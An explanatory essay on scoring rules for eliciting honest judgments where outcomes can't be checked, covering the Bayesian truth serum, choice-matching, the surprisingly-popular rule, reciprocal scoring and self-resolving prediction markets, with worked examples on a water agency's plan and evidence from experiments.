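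But "truth" in this argument means whatever determines the share of people who give each answer. If all the reviewers rely on the same optimistic rainfall records, those who agree with the records will score highest, whatever happens to the reservoirs.

### What the guarantee assumes

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's theorem with four assumptions: a common prior, a prior that treats all judges alike, signals that are independent given the truth, and a large group.

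The organiser no longer has to know the common prior, but the judges still have to share it. Otherwise, a judge can get a higher expected score by lying. Suppose one reviewer started with a 0.9 probability that the plan is sound, knows that everyone else started at 0.5, and then gets an unfavourable signal. This reviewer still thinks the plan is sound with probability 0.72, so expects an information score of −0.36 for answering truthfully and 0.08 for saying "favourable".

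The answers and predictions that the serum collects can at least be used to check whether reviewers share a common prior. If they do, reviewers who give the same answer should also make the same prediction, so a wide spread of predictions among those who say "sound" suggests that they don't. Lehmann notes that no study had reported this check.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum to train language models, cites two cases from Prelec in which honesty's advantage shrinks towards zero. In one, everyone already knows how opinion is divided. If a trade journal has just published a poll of engineers on the plan, all the reviewers will predict its figures and no answer can be surprising. In the other, people give the same answer for different reasons. Two reviewers may both say "unsound", one because of the rainfall model and the other because of the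 budget, and expect quite different answers from their colleagues. Both cases seem likely for a strategic plan that people have debated in public.

The lazy panel is also still a problem. If all the reviewers say "sound" without reading the plan and predict that everyone will, each scores zero. With α at 1, any panel's scores add up to zero, so honest reviewers earn no more on average and also have to read the plan. The agency can fix this by lowering α, because the average score is (1 − α) times the average information score, and the average information score is 0.10 on the honest panel and zero on the lazy one. But the exact ranking of reviewers holds only when α is 1, so the agency has to choose between rewarding the panel for its work and identifying its best members. Lowering α doesn't help against a panel that swaps the two labels throughout, because that panel always earns the same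 as an honest one.

### A version for small panels

The original formula can reward lying when the panel is small. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three judges, where a judge with a favourable signal expects a total score of −0.45 for answering honestly and 0.30 for lying.

The trouble comes from an adjustment that stops any share from being zero. With three judges, the formula estimates each share from a single judge's answer, and the adjustment turns a share of 1 into two thirds and a share of 0 into one third. In the example, a judge who says "favourable" also predicts that 76 per cent will say so. Even if the only judge counted says "favourable", the adjusted share is two thirds, so the answer seems less common than predicted. Honesty is the better strategy on a large enough panel, but the size required depends on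 the prior. The agency doesn't know the prior, so it can't tell whether ten reviewers are enough.

Witkowski and Parkes's version of the truth serum, first published in 2012, works for any panel of three or more people if the question has only two possible answers. Suppose the organiser is scoring Ann, and Ben and Cara are two of her colleagues.

1. All three give an answer and predict the share of "favourable" answers.
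2. The organiser takes Ben's prediction and moves it up if Ann said "favourable" or down if she said "unfavourable". The size of the move is the distance from Ben's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. The organiser treats the adjusted number as a forecast that Cara will say "favourable" and awards Ann one minus its Brier penalty.
4. The organiser scores Ann's own prediction against Cara's answer in the same way and adds the two scores.

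If Ann knew both her own signal and Ben's, she would be more confident than Ben that Cara will say "favourable" when her own signal was favourable, and less confident when it was unfavourable. The expected Brier penalty rises with the squared distance between the forecast and Ann's belief, so moving Ben's prediction towards her belief is always better than moving it equally far the other way. In our example, Ann expects 0.71 from step 3 if she is honest and 0.59 if she lies after a favourable signal, and 0.68 and 0.53 after an unfavourable one.

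Nobody owes money under this rule, and the organiser doesn't have to guess how many reviewers are enough. But if all the reviewers answer "favourable" without reading anything and predict that everyone else will too, each gets the maximum of 2 points, while honest reviewers average 1.47. Ten reviewers who know each other could easily work this out.

The judges still need a common prior. In a separate paper, Witkowski and Parkes remove that requirement by questioning each judge before and after the judge gets a signal. Like the similar remedy for peer prediction, this doesn't work when people have already formed their opinions before they are first questioned.

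### Choice-matching

Cvitanić and colleagues' alternative, choice-matching, allows any number of answers. Each reviewer again gives an answer and a prediction, and the organiser scores the predictions with a strictly proper rule. The reviewer's payment is

λS + (1 − λ)S̄,

where S is the score of the reviewer's own prediction, S̄ is the average prediction score of the other reviewers who gave the same answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If any answer on the list was chosen by none of the other reviewers, the payment is zero.

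A reviewer's answer determines which group's predictions count towards the reviewer's score. A reviewer with a favourable signal expects 66 per cent of the panel to say "favourable". Honest colleagues who say "favourable" will predict 66 per cent and those who say "unfavourable" will predict 41 per cent, so the reviewer does best by saying "favourable". On a large panel, with λ at one half and a quadratic penalty summed over both answers, joining the wrong group lowers the reviewer's score by 0.064 points on average.

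People who give the same answer rarely make identical predictions. Cvitanić and colleagues show that they still have an incentive to answer truthfully if, roughly, their beliefs are closer to one another's than to those of people who give a different answer. Most participants can also skip the prediction and receive the average score of those who gave the same answer.

Another task can replace the prediction if people with different honest answers would make different choices in it. For example, a company testing a new product could let each participant choose an existing product from a list. The participant then receives either that product or one chosen by someone who gave the new product the same rating.

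If everybody gives the same answer, nobody gets paid, so judges earn nothing by all giving one fixed answer without doing the work. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that if judges with the same signal use the same strategy, the only strict equilibria are honesty and its relabellings. But honest reviewers may also agree unanimously. On the agency's panel of ten, an honest reviewer would find the other nine unanimous, and so get nothing, about 9 per cent of the time.

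Choice-matching can also tempt people to give a false answer so that they are grouped with the best predictors. In a survey about occupations, a respondent might claim to be a labour economist because labour economists know how common each occupation is. Similarly, if the reviewers who call the plan "unsound" are known to be well connected, a reviewer who thinks it sound could gain by also calling it unsound.

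### Choosing an answer instead of paying for one

The agency may also want to know which answer to believe. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, often called the "surprisingly popular" answer. This rule uses the same two reports as the truth serum, but to choose an answer rather than to pay the judges.

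The rule can beat a majority vote when one answer is popular whether or not it is right. Suppose reviewers get favourable signals from 90 per cent of sound plans and 60 per cent of unsound ones, and start from even odds. Those with a favourable signal put the probability of soundness at 0.6, so they say "sound" and expect 78 per cent of the panel to say the same. Those with an unfavourable signal put it at 0.2, so they say "unsound" but still expect 66 per cent to say "sound". If the plan is unsound, 60 per cent will say "sound" and the majority will be wrong. But the reviewers predicted 73 per cent on average, so the rule picks "unsound".

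Now suppose the plan is sound. Of the reviewers, 70 per cent say so and expect 90 per cent of the panel to agree. The other 30 per cent say "unsound" because they trust a flawed rainfall model, and they expect 80 per cent of the panel to disagree with them because they know few colleagues use it.

| | Unsound plan, popular answer wrong | Sound plan, minority misled |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying "sound" | 60% | 70% |
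| Average prediction | 73% | 87% |
| Majority picks | Sound (wrong) | Sound (right) |
| Rule picks | Unsound (right) | Unsound (wrong) |

In both cases, "unsound" is a minority view that is more common than predicted. The rule cannot distinguish a minority that knows something the others have missed from one that is making an unusual mistake.

The rule is also easy to manipulate. A reviewer who wants the agency to reject the plan can say "unsound" and predict that nearly everyone will say "sound", and both reports push the result towards "unsound". To make honesty an equilibrium, the agency would have to add payments. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) does this for a related method, in part by scoring predictions of the group's average belief against the actual average.

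### Evidence from surveys

The strongest experimental support comes from cases where researchers knew what honest answers should look like overall. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to flip a coin five times and report the results, and paid them a cent for every head they reported. In a control group of 2,032 people, 43 per cent of the reported flips were tails. The researchers told another 1,822 people that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third by information score would get 50 cents. This group reported 47 per cent tails, which more than halved the gap to the 50 per cent expected from honest reports.

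In a second experiment, about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The serum again made the reports more honest, though they were still far from evenly spread. Some participants could see the current score for each answer, but their reported rolls did not differ significantly from those of participants who could not.

These experiments are better evidence that people respond to being checked than that Prelec's formula works. Everyone knows how often a fair coin lands on tails, so people learn nothing about others' flips from their own, and the argument that honest answers should be surprisingly common doesn't apply. The people who flipped coins also never saw their scores. Being told that an algorithm was detecting lies may have been enough to make them more honest.

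The same doubt applies to an earlier use of the serum, in which John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked researchers about their own questionable research practices. According to Cvitanić and colleagues, respondents in that survey were told that honesty was in their interest and that they didn't need to understand the formula. Such instructions change the overall distribution of answers, but it isn't clear how many people believe them.

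A later study tried to separate the possible causes. In 2022, Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, published a registered report, a study whose plan reviewers approve before data collection. They asked 706 people in the UK for their views on seven subjects, such as torture and determinism, and randomly assigned them to four groups:

- a control group with a flat payment;
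- a group with a chance of a bonus for "quality" answers but no mention of the serum;
- a group that predicted other people's answers alongside their own, without a bonus;
- a group with the full serum, including the predictions, the bonus and the instructions about truth-telling.

The full serum made no significant difference on any of the seven questions compared with the control group, although the result for one question narrowly missed the significance threshold. Schoenegger's earlier study had found differences on four of the same questions. The new study could reliably detect only effects about as large as the earlier study's average or larger, so a smaller effect remains possible.

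In some of the other comparisons, the groups' answers differed on one or two questions, which Schoenegger and Verheyen treat as weak evidence that making predictions changes people's answers. But those tests ignored chance variation in one group's answers, which exaggerates differences between two samples. Tests that allowed for chance variation in both groups found no significant differences. Because the study found no clear effect, it can't show whether the incentive or the instructions cause the serum's effect.

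In *Does Truth Pay?*, another registered report, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten sensitive statements, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. They predicted that the serum would make people more candid and so raise agreement, but agreement was lower with the serum. Average scores were about 23 with it and 25 without it, on a scale from 10 to 50 (a standardized difference of −0.36). Paying half of the bonuses midway, to show that the money was real, made no significant difference.

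Neville and Williams suggest that people who knew an algorithm was examining their answers may have tried harder to look respectable. They also suggest that the serum may have made people think more carefully and reject statements they would otherwise have accepted. Without knowing what participants really believed, they can't distinguish between these explanations. A change in answers is not enough to show that a method has made people more honest.

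None of these experiments asked experts to forecast events, a task closer to what the agency needs. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists projects on political forecasting, medical diagnosis and chess, so researchers have at least applied the method in areas where they can eventually check the answers.

The 2017, 2022 and 2025 experiments also paid bonuses differently from the scheme Prelec analysed. They gave a fixed amount to the top third or half of participants, whereas his theorem concerns participants who maximize their expected score. A participant who only needs to finish above a cut-off may do better with a riskier answer, as on the forecasting platforms that reward only the top few places. These studies therefore tested the serum as researchers have tended to use it, but did not test a payment proportional to the score.

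## Reciprocal scoring: predicting the forecasts of another skilled group

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters who have been accurate in the past earn more the closer they come to the predictions of another group of accurate forecasters. The formula is much simpler than the truth serum's, but the method depends more on choosing good judges. An organiser can use the truth serum with any judges and relies on its formula to keep them honest. Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody will ever be able to check, including the one that matters most to the water agency, which is how much rationing the plan would prevent.

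The idea goes back to 1936, when John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. The precedent is unpromising because the players end up guessing one another's guesses and don't have to consider which faces are beautiful. Karger and colleagues expect a better result when all the players have a reputation for being right.

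### The procedure

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Team members research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit individual forecasts.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
4. Each forecaster's payment falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the *other* team's median.

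Suppose the five members of Team A forecast 8, 12, 15, 18 and 60 days of rationing. Their median is 15, so a member of Team B who forecast 18 gets a penalty of 9 and one who forecast 25 gets a penalty of 100. The organiser uses the median because the single forecast of 60 raises the mean to 22.6.

The organiser needs no prior and no fixed list of answers, and can pay everyone as soon as both teams have finished. Recruiting the teams takes much longer. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, separating consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions. The Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that first identified "superforecasters", needed nine months to do this. The agency would therefore have to borrow forecasters who had already proved themselves elsewhere.

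### Asking what a policy would change

In the mask-mandate example, comparing two ordinary conditional forecasts can make a policy that saves lives appear to increase deaths. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mandate, a severe pandemic would kill 400,000 people and a mild one 200,000. A mandate would prevent a tenth of the deaths in either case. The government must decide now, and will impose a mandate with probability 0.8 if the pandemic is severe and 0.2 if it is mild.

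| What the forecaster estimates | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Deaths, given that the government chooses a mandate | 324,000 |
| Deaths, given that it chooses not to | 240,000 |
| Deaths, whatever the government does | 282,000 |
| Deaths if a mandate starts today, all else equal | 270,000 |
| Deaths if no mandate starts, all else equal | 300,000 |

Honest answers to the first two questions make the mandate appear to cause 84,000 deaths. Karger and colleagues instead use the third and fourth questions, whose answers imply that it saves 12,000 lives. The mandate's full effect is to save 30,000 lives, but the estimate is lower because answers to the third question already allow for an even chance that the government will impose a mandate anyway. To estimate the full effect, an organiser can also ask the fifth question, as Karger and colleagues suggest in a footnote.

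The policy has to start immediately. If forecasters were asked about a mandate starting a year from now, they would need to estimate its effect for every way the pandemic might have developed by then and average the results.

This wording would make sense under any scoring method. But no one will observe both 270,000 and 300,000 deaths in the same pandemic, so a proper scoring rule can't score the forecasters' estimate of the difference. Reciprocal scoring can, because it compares their estimate with that of another team that answered the same questions.

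### Why forecasters would do the work

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger of laziness with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a large prize if they all give the same answer and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, because anyone who departs from the shared answer loses the prize.

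Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the serious modelling and that the others know somebody will. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling themselves. The argument also holds with a million forecasters, even if nobody knows which of them is Anna.

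But it works only because Anna can deny everyone else the prize. She can't do that under the rule Karger and colleagues recommend, which uses the other team's median. If ten of the eleven people on Anna's team answer 0, their median is 0 and the other team does best by answering 0 too. The median reaches 500 million only if at least six of the eleven do the modelling. So the organiser needs a majority of each team to do the modelling, and each team has to be confident that a majority of the other will.

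Reciprocal scoring depends heavily on the forecasters' reputations. In 2021, the Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* pointed out that if a tournament has many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict the weak ones' answers and everyone will converge on those. Superforecasters avoid this because they know that the others are good, and that the others know it too.

Karger and colleagues also suggest making all forecasters contribute visibly to their team's discussion, and offering a separate prize for the best written reasoning, with outside judges. These measures reward effort directly, so they help even if the forecasters doubt one another. (Friends on opposite teams could still agree on a number in advance, which is a problem for any peer-based score.)

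### The pull towards what everyone already believes

Suppose now that everyone is diligent. Karger and colleagues use a model in which a forecaster who reports f gets the utility

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

- θ is the true answer and f̄ is the average of the other forecasters' reports.
- α is how much the forecaster cares about being right for its own sake.
- π is the size of the reward for being close to the others.
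- C(e) is the cost of effort e, which buys a more precise signal.

The best report is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth to be and what they expect the others to say:

f = [α E(θ | signal) + π E(f̄ | signal)] / (α + π)

(The preprint omits the division by α + π.)

Karger and colleagues assume a *flat prior*: before doing any research, the forecasters consider every number equally likely. A forecaster whose research points to 20 days of rationing then expects the truth to be 20. If the others report honestly, the forecaster also expects their average to be 20, and so should report 20 whatever the weights are.

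Good forecasters usually have some prior information, though. Suppose both teams know that similar cities average 10 days of rationing, and that this prior is as precise as one forecaster's research. A forecaster whose research points to 20 days should honestly forecast 15. This forecaster expects the others' research to average 15 too, and their honest forecasts to average 12.5, because they will also allow for the prior. If the payment depends only on matching them, 12.5 is a better report than 15. But the others can reason the same way, which lowers the best report to 11.25, then to 10.6, and eventually to 10.

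To find where this ends in general, let w be the weight that an honest forecaster gives to their own research (here one half) and let μ be the prior mean. Suppose everyone with signal x reports μ + k(x − μ). A forecaster then expects the others to average μ + kw(x − μ). Putting this into the formula for the best report and solving for k gives

k = αw / (α + π(1 − w)).

| What the forecaster cares about | k | Report after a signal of 20 |
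|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 1/2 | 15 |
| Truth and peers equally | 1/3 | 13.3 |
| Peers nine times as much as truth | 1/11 | 10.9 |
| Peers only | 0 | 10 |

With a flat prior, w is 1, so k is also 1 for any prize as long as the forecaster cares about the truth at all, which is why the problem doesn't appear in the original model. The problem complicates the advice of Karger and colleagues to offer larger prizes to encourage effort. A larger π moves reports towards the prior, and the extra effort partly offsets this by making the research more precise. In the nine-to-one case, research three times as precise raises the report from 10.9 to 12.3, but the honest forecast would then be 17.5. Forecasters who care only about the prize have no reason to do any research, because their reports won't reflect it.

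The forecasters in this example leave out the evidence that the agency wanted to buy, even though none of them has colluded and all of them may be excellent at forecasting.

### Common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, had already studied the general case, in which two people answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. In one online game that collects labels for images, two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may therefore type "bird" in case the partner doesn't recognise it.

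Waggoner and Chen prove that these payments always have an equilibrium in which both people give the best answer based on their *common knowledge*, meaning what they both know, both know that they both know, and so on. The forecasters' common knowledge includes the 10-day average but not each person's own research. When people estimate an average under a squared penalty, the chain of reasoning from 15 to 12.5 to 11.25 always ends at the common-knowledge answer.

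No other payment rule can guarantee more than this without assumptions about how the judges' information is related. Peer prediction and the truth serum can elicit private signals only because they rely on such assumptions. Waggoner and Chen also show that uninformative equilibria are almost impossible to avoid when nobody can verify the answers.

Asking for verdicts can work out worse than asking for numbers. In an example adapted from Waggoner and Chen, there is a 0.40 chance of no rationing, 0.35 of summer rationing and 0.25 of year-round rationing. Alice can tell whether there will be any rationing, while Ben can tell only whether it will be year-round. The agency asks both whether the city will ration water, and pays them if they agree.

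When Ben knows that rationing won't be year-round, he thinks no rationing is slightly more likely than summer rationing (0.40 against 0.35), so he says "no". When Alice knows that rationing is coming, she sees a 58 per cent chance that it will be in summer only and that Ben will therefore say "no", so she says "no" too. Ben then has no reason to say "yes" even when he knows that rationing will be year-round. In that case both are certain that the city will ration water, but both report that it won't. They would have done better to ignore their private information and say "yes", since the chance of rationing was 60 per cent on common knowledge alone.

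The damage depends on how much of the useful evidence is common knowledge. If the best evidence is in a few well-known studies that every superforecaster will read, reciprocal scoring does little damage. It would do more on the agency's panel, where one reviewer has rebuilt the plan's rainfall model and knows something nobody else does.

### Evidence that only one forecaster has

Karger and colleagues note that a forecaster who has read an article in an uncommon language has an incentive to ignore it if they doubt that the other team has seen it. Their remedy is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The forecaster can then safely assume that the other team knows about it.

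That figure is the chance that nobody on the other team has found the article, but the payment depends on the team's median, which one informed member barely moves. On average, five of the 50 will find it. If those five raise their forecasts above everyone else's and the other 45 keep theirs, the median moves only to about the 56th percentile of the forecasts the team would have made without the article. For the remedy to work, someone has to post the article and persuade about half the team.

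The person who finds the article gains nothing directly from persuading teammates, because this changes their own team's median, which affects only the other team's payments. Smaller teams are also more likely to miss the article altogether, and a team of a dozen has a 28 per cent chance of doing so.

After their second study, which used two teams of about a dozen, Karger and colleagues surveyed the participants anonymously, and 19 responded. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by 15 per cent on average. Seven people, presumably the same seven, said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's even if it was inaccurate. Three said they had allowed for information that the other team might not have.

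These answers fit the model reasonably well. The forecasters shifted their reports towards the shared view, but much less than people who cared only about the prize would have. Self-reports may understate how much they did this, however, because these forecasters had built their reputations on giving honest probabilities.

### A test on questions with known answers

The first study asked whether people forecast as well when their score depends on other forecasters as when it depends on events. In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues put ten questions about 30 June to members of the public recruited online, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID cases in New York. After excluding people who rushed, failed the attention checks or gave impossible answers, they had 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups:

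- 423 people competed for five $100 prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes (the Brier group);
- 428 competed for the same prizes for coming closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters (the reciprocal group);
- 433 entered a lottery for the same prizes, with no reward for accuracy (the control group).

For each question, participants gave five numbers. They thought the result had a 5 per cent chance of falling below the lowest number and a 95 per cent chance of falling below the highest. The main measure was the squared error of the middle number, rescaled so that the control group's average was zero. Lower scores are better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average.

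| Group | Median error, middle number | Median error, all five numbers | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the middle number, the reciprocal group did almost exactly as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the control group (p = 0.001). The non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, because the standard errors are consistent with a true gap of up to roughly 0.14 in either direction. That is large compared with the Brier group's advantage over the control group, which was 0.19.

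The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group when all five numbers were scored together (p = 0.03). This difference may matter less than it seems, because the measure isn't proper. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five numbers, so forecasters would score best by giving their average expectation five times and hiding their uncertainty. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so narrower ranges may partly explain its better score, whether or not they were justified.

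A more serious limitation is that the test wasn't purely reciprocal. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so they had no reason to predict anyone else's forecasts, and an endless regress of guesses about guesses could not start. In the rationing example, a forecaster with a signal of 20 should report 12.5 when trying to match honest peers with equally precise research. As the panel becomes better informed, its forecasts get closer to the truth, and the forecaster's best report rises towards her honest forecast of 15. A well-informed panel that is itself trying to predict the outcome is therefore the easiest case for the method.

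The instructions may also have influenced the result. They told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so participants may simply have forecast the events. Asked about new COVID cases in India, the reciprocal group's typical answer was about 122,000 and the Brier group's was 118,000, while the superforecasters said 75,000. On that question, at least, people who were trying to match the panel came no closer to it than people who were trying to predict the event. (The instructions also said that the superforecasters' scores would depend on one another's forecasts, which contradicts the design described in the paper.)

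### Thirteen pandemic policies

The second study paid two skilled teams to predict each other. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters each, and the final sample was 22 people. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID in 2020 and in 2021. They also estimated how each of 11 single policies and two bundles of policies would change the 2020 total if it started immediately across the country. The tournament lasted two weeks. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then could see their own team's forecasts and discuss them.

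The forecasters expected the largest saving, 48,000 lives in 2020, from a bundle that combined a mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks for everyone. Their separate estimates for those three policies add up to 64,750, so they thought the policies' effects would overlap. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save nobody in 2020. The two teams ranked the 13 policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations were lower for the lower and upper parts of the range of possible savings, at 0.60 and 0.74 respectively.

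No one can check the estimates of lives saved, but two of the forecasts can be compared with recorded deaths. For 2020, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths and the official count was just under 379,000. The forecasters had given a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent to a count at least that high. For 2021, they predicted 110,212 deaths, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. They had given only a 5 per cent chance that the total for the whole year would exceed 300,000.

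The two misses show how teams can agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose both teams' medians are too low by the same amount b, and each also has its own random error. Subtracting one median from the other cancels b and leaves only the random errors. If both teams had predicted exactly 280,000 deaths for 2020, every forecaster who reported that number would have earned a perfect reciprocal score for a forecast that was 99,000 too low. Two related misses in an unusual crisis don't prove that the forecasters were poor, though, and Brier scoring might have produced the same numbers.

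Agreement between separate teams shows that the ranking didn't depend much on which dozen forecasters produced it. A policymaker would have good reason to ignore a ranking that changed completely from one team to the next. However, the teams drew on published models, medical studies and news stories, so their evidence wasn't independent just because they never communicated. The study also had no comparison teams paid a flat fee or offered a prize based on outcomes, and two such teams of experienced forecasters might have agreed just as well.

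Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research on similar policies, and some of it matched. A study of 114 areas in Europe found that bans on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second to last. But they had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The order in the tournament was stricter than most that American states introduced, which may explain some of the difference.

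Even a match between the forecasts and existing research is hard to interpret. *Mantic Monday 11/15* found the forecasters' ranking broadly similar to that of a well-known study by Brauner and colleagues, but didn't consider this very impressive, because a sensible forecaster would look for the best available study and repeat its results. Repeating them might be what a policymaker needs, but it wouldn't show that the forecasters had added anything.

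There is better evidence on how well people predict the effects of interventions that are later measured. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts of research results, covering 100 projects, 66 of which had reported their findings. The average forecast was a good guide to a treatment's actual effect, although forecasters generally expected effects to be larger than they were. If the same is true of pandemic policies, the ranking of policies deserves more trust than the estimates of lives saved. Those forecasts didn't use reciprocal scoring, so they don't show whether its incentives help.

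### Pairing the two kinds of question

Karger and colleagues released their paper in October 2021 as a preprint marked as not peer reviewed. An important comparison remains to be done, in which researchers would pay two skilled teams to predict each other, pay a third according to outcomes, and give all three questions that resolve within months. If the teams predicting each other shade their forecasts heavily towards the prior, they should do worse than the third on questions where individual forecasters have useful private evidence.

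Two members of the original team soon described the method more cautiously. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on other people's judgments a "silver standard" and say that researchers should treat them warily, as imperfect substitutes for scores based on outcomes. They would trust such a score only if it reduces random variation, reduces bias or predicts facts that people can check. The agreement between the two COVID teams is relevant only to random variation. The method was also part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term risks in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

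The 2022 proposal also changes the procedure, which could reduce the shading. Forecasters answer each long-run question twice, first with their own forecast of the outcome and then with a prediction of the other team's median forecast. In the rationing example, a forecaster could answer 15 to the first question and 12.5 to the second. The organiser would get the forecaster's honest forecast, and the second answer would be scored against the other team's forecasts of the outcome rather than its predictions of the first team's forecasts.

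However, the organiser can pay promptly only for the second answer. The first can't be scored for six years, so forecasters have the same weak incentive to work on it as the agency's reviewers had at the start. Forecasters who do the research to predict the other team well may answer both questions carefully, but any evidence they have that the other team lacks would earn them nothing until the outcome is known.

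## Settling a question on a later, better-informed judgment

Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster earns nothing for evidence that the other team lacks. One remedy is to score each forecaster against someone who reports later and has seen that forecaster's report. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use this idea to design a market that works without the outcome ever being known.

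### The procedure

1. Reviewers report one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states a probability that the plan is sound.
2. After every report, the organiser makes a random draw that ends the market with a small, fixed probability.
3. When the market ends, the last report becomes the reference forecast.
4. The organiser pays the last few reviewers a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how far they improved on the report before theirs, judged against the reference.

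The score in step 4 is *negative cross-entropy*, which is the log score with the reference forecast in place of the outcome. If the reference is r, a report of q scores r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q). With a final forecast of 0.8 as the reference, a report of 0.6 scores 0.8 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = −0.592, and a report of 0.8 scores −0.500. Each reviewer's payment is their score minus the previous reviewer's, so moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.092 points.

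Lehmann thinks "market" is the wrong name for sequential peer prediction, but the same payments can be made through trading. Reviewers would buy and sell contracts that pay out the final probability instead of 0 or 1.

### Why the final forecast can replace the outcome

Take the reviewers from the peer prediction example, who start at even odds and get favourable signals from 80 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of unsound ones. The first reviewer has a favourable signal and believes that the plan is sound with probability 0.727. If one more reviewer reports before the market ends, there are two possibilities:

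- With probability 0.664, the second reviewer also has a favourable signal and reports 0.877.
- With probability 0.336, the second reviewer has an unfavourable signal and reports 0.432.

The average of the two final forecasts is 0.664 × 0.877 + 0.336 × 0.432 = 0.727, which is the first reviewer's current probability. This holds for any number of later reviewers, as long as the last one knows everything the first one knew. A reviewer who expects further evidence to raise their probability on average should already have raised it.

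The first reviewer's expected score is E(r) ln q + (1 − E(r)) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals E(r). E(r) is both the reviewer's best prediction of the final forecast and the reviewer's own belief, so reporting that belief honestly gives the highest expected score.

This argument fails with separate teams. Suppose the reference is a reviewer on another team who has one signal, never sees the first reviewer's report, and will report either 0.727 or 0.222. A first reviewer who believes 0.727 expects the reference to average 0.557, and so does best to report 0.557, which is much closer to the prior. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this incentive to misreport disappears if the other team collects enough independent evidence, but they prefer a single market because two separate markets would each combine only half of what the reviewers know.

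### Misleading the judges who come later

Later reviewers read the first reviewer's report and act on it, so the first reviewer might gain by misleading them. The derivation doesn't account for this, because it assumes the first reviewer can predict the final forecast but not influence it.

In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a reviewer's evidence puts the plan at 0.49, though different evidence would have put it at 0.99. Only one more person will report, and that person knows almost nothing. If the reviewer honestly reports 0.49, the final forecast is about 0.49 and the reviewer scores −0.693. Falsely reporting 0.99 moves the final forecast to about 0.99 and raises the score to −0.055, because cross-entropy gives confident agreement a higher score than uncertain agreement.

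The defence is to make sure that enough people report in between. Let Δ be the gap between what a reviewer believes and what they expect the final forecast to be after a false report. If k reviewers follow, the paper proves that

|Δ| ≤ ¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)ᵏ.

Here every signal has probability at least η, and the signals from sound and unsound plans overlap by at most 1 − δ. For the agency's reviewers, η is 0.2 and the overlap is √(0.8 × 0.3) + √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.864, so each further reviewer reduces the bound by about 14 per cent.

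The last k reviewers get a flat fee because too few reviewers follow them to guarantee that honesty is their best strategy. If k is large enough, honest reporting, together with the belief that everyone else has been honest, is a strict equilibrium. To calculate that k, the organiser must know how far apart the reviewers' possible signals are. Without that knowledge, the organiser can still choose a k that keeps any gain from lying small, which makes honesty an approximate equilibrium. Both results need a common prior, independent signals and stochastic relevance, as the original peer prediction method does. Here stochastic relevance also lets later reviewers work out from a report what its author saw. The only new assumption is that no reviewer's evidence is almost worthless or almost conclusive.

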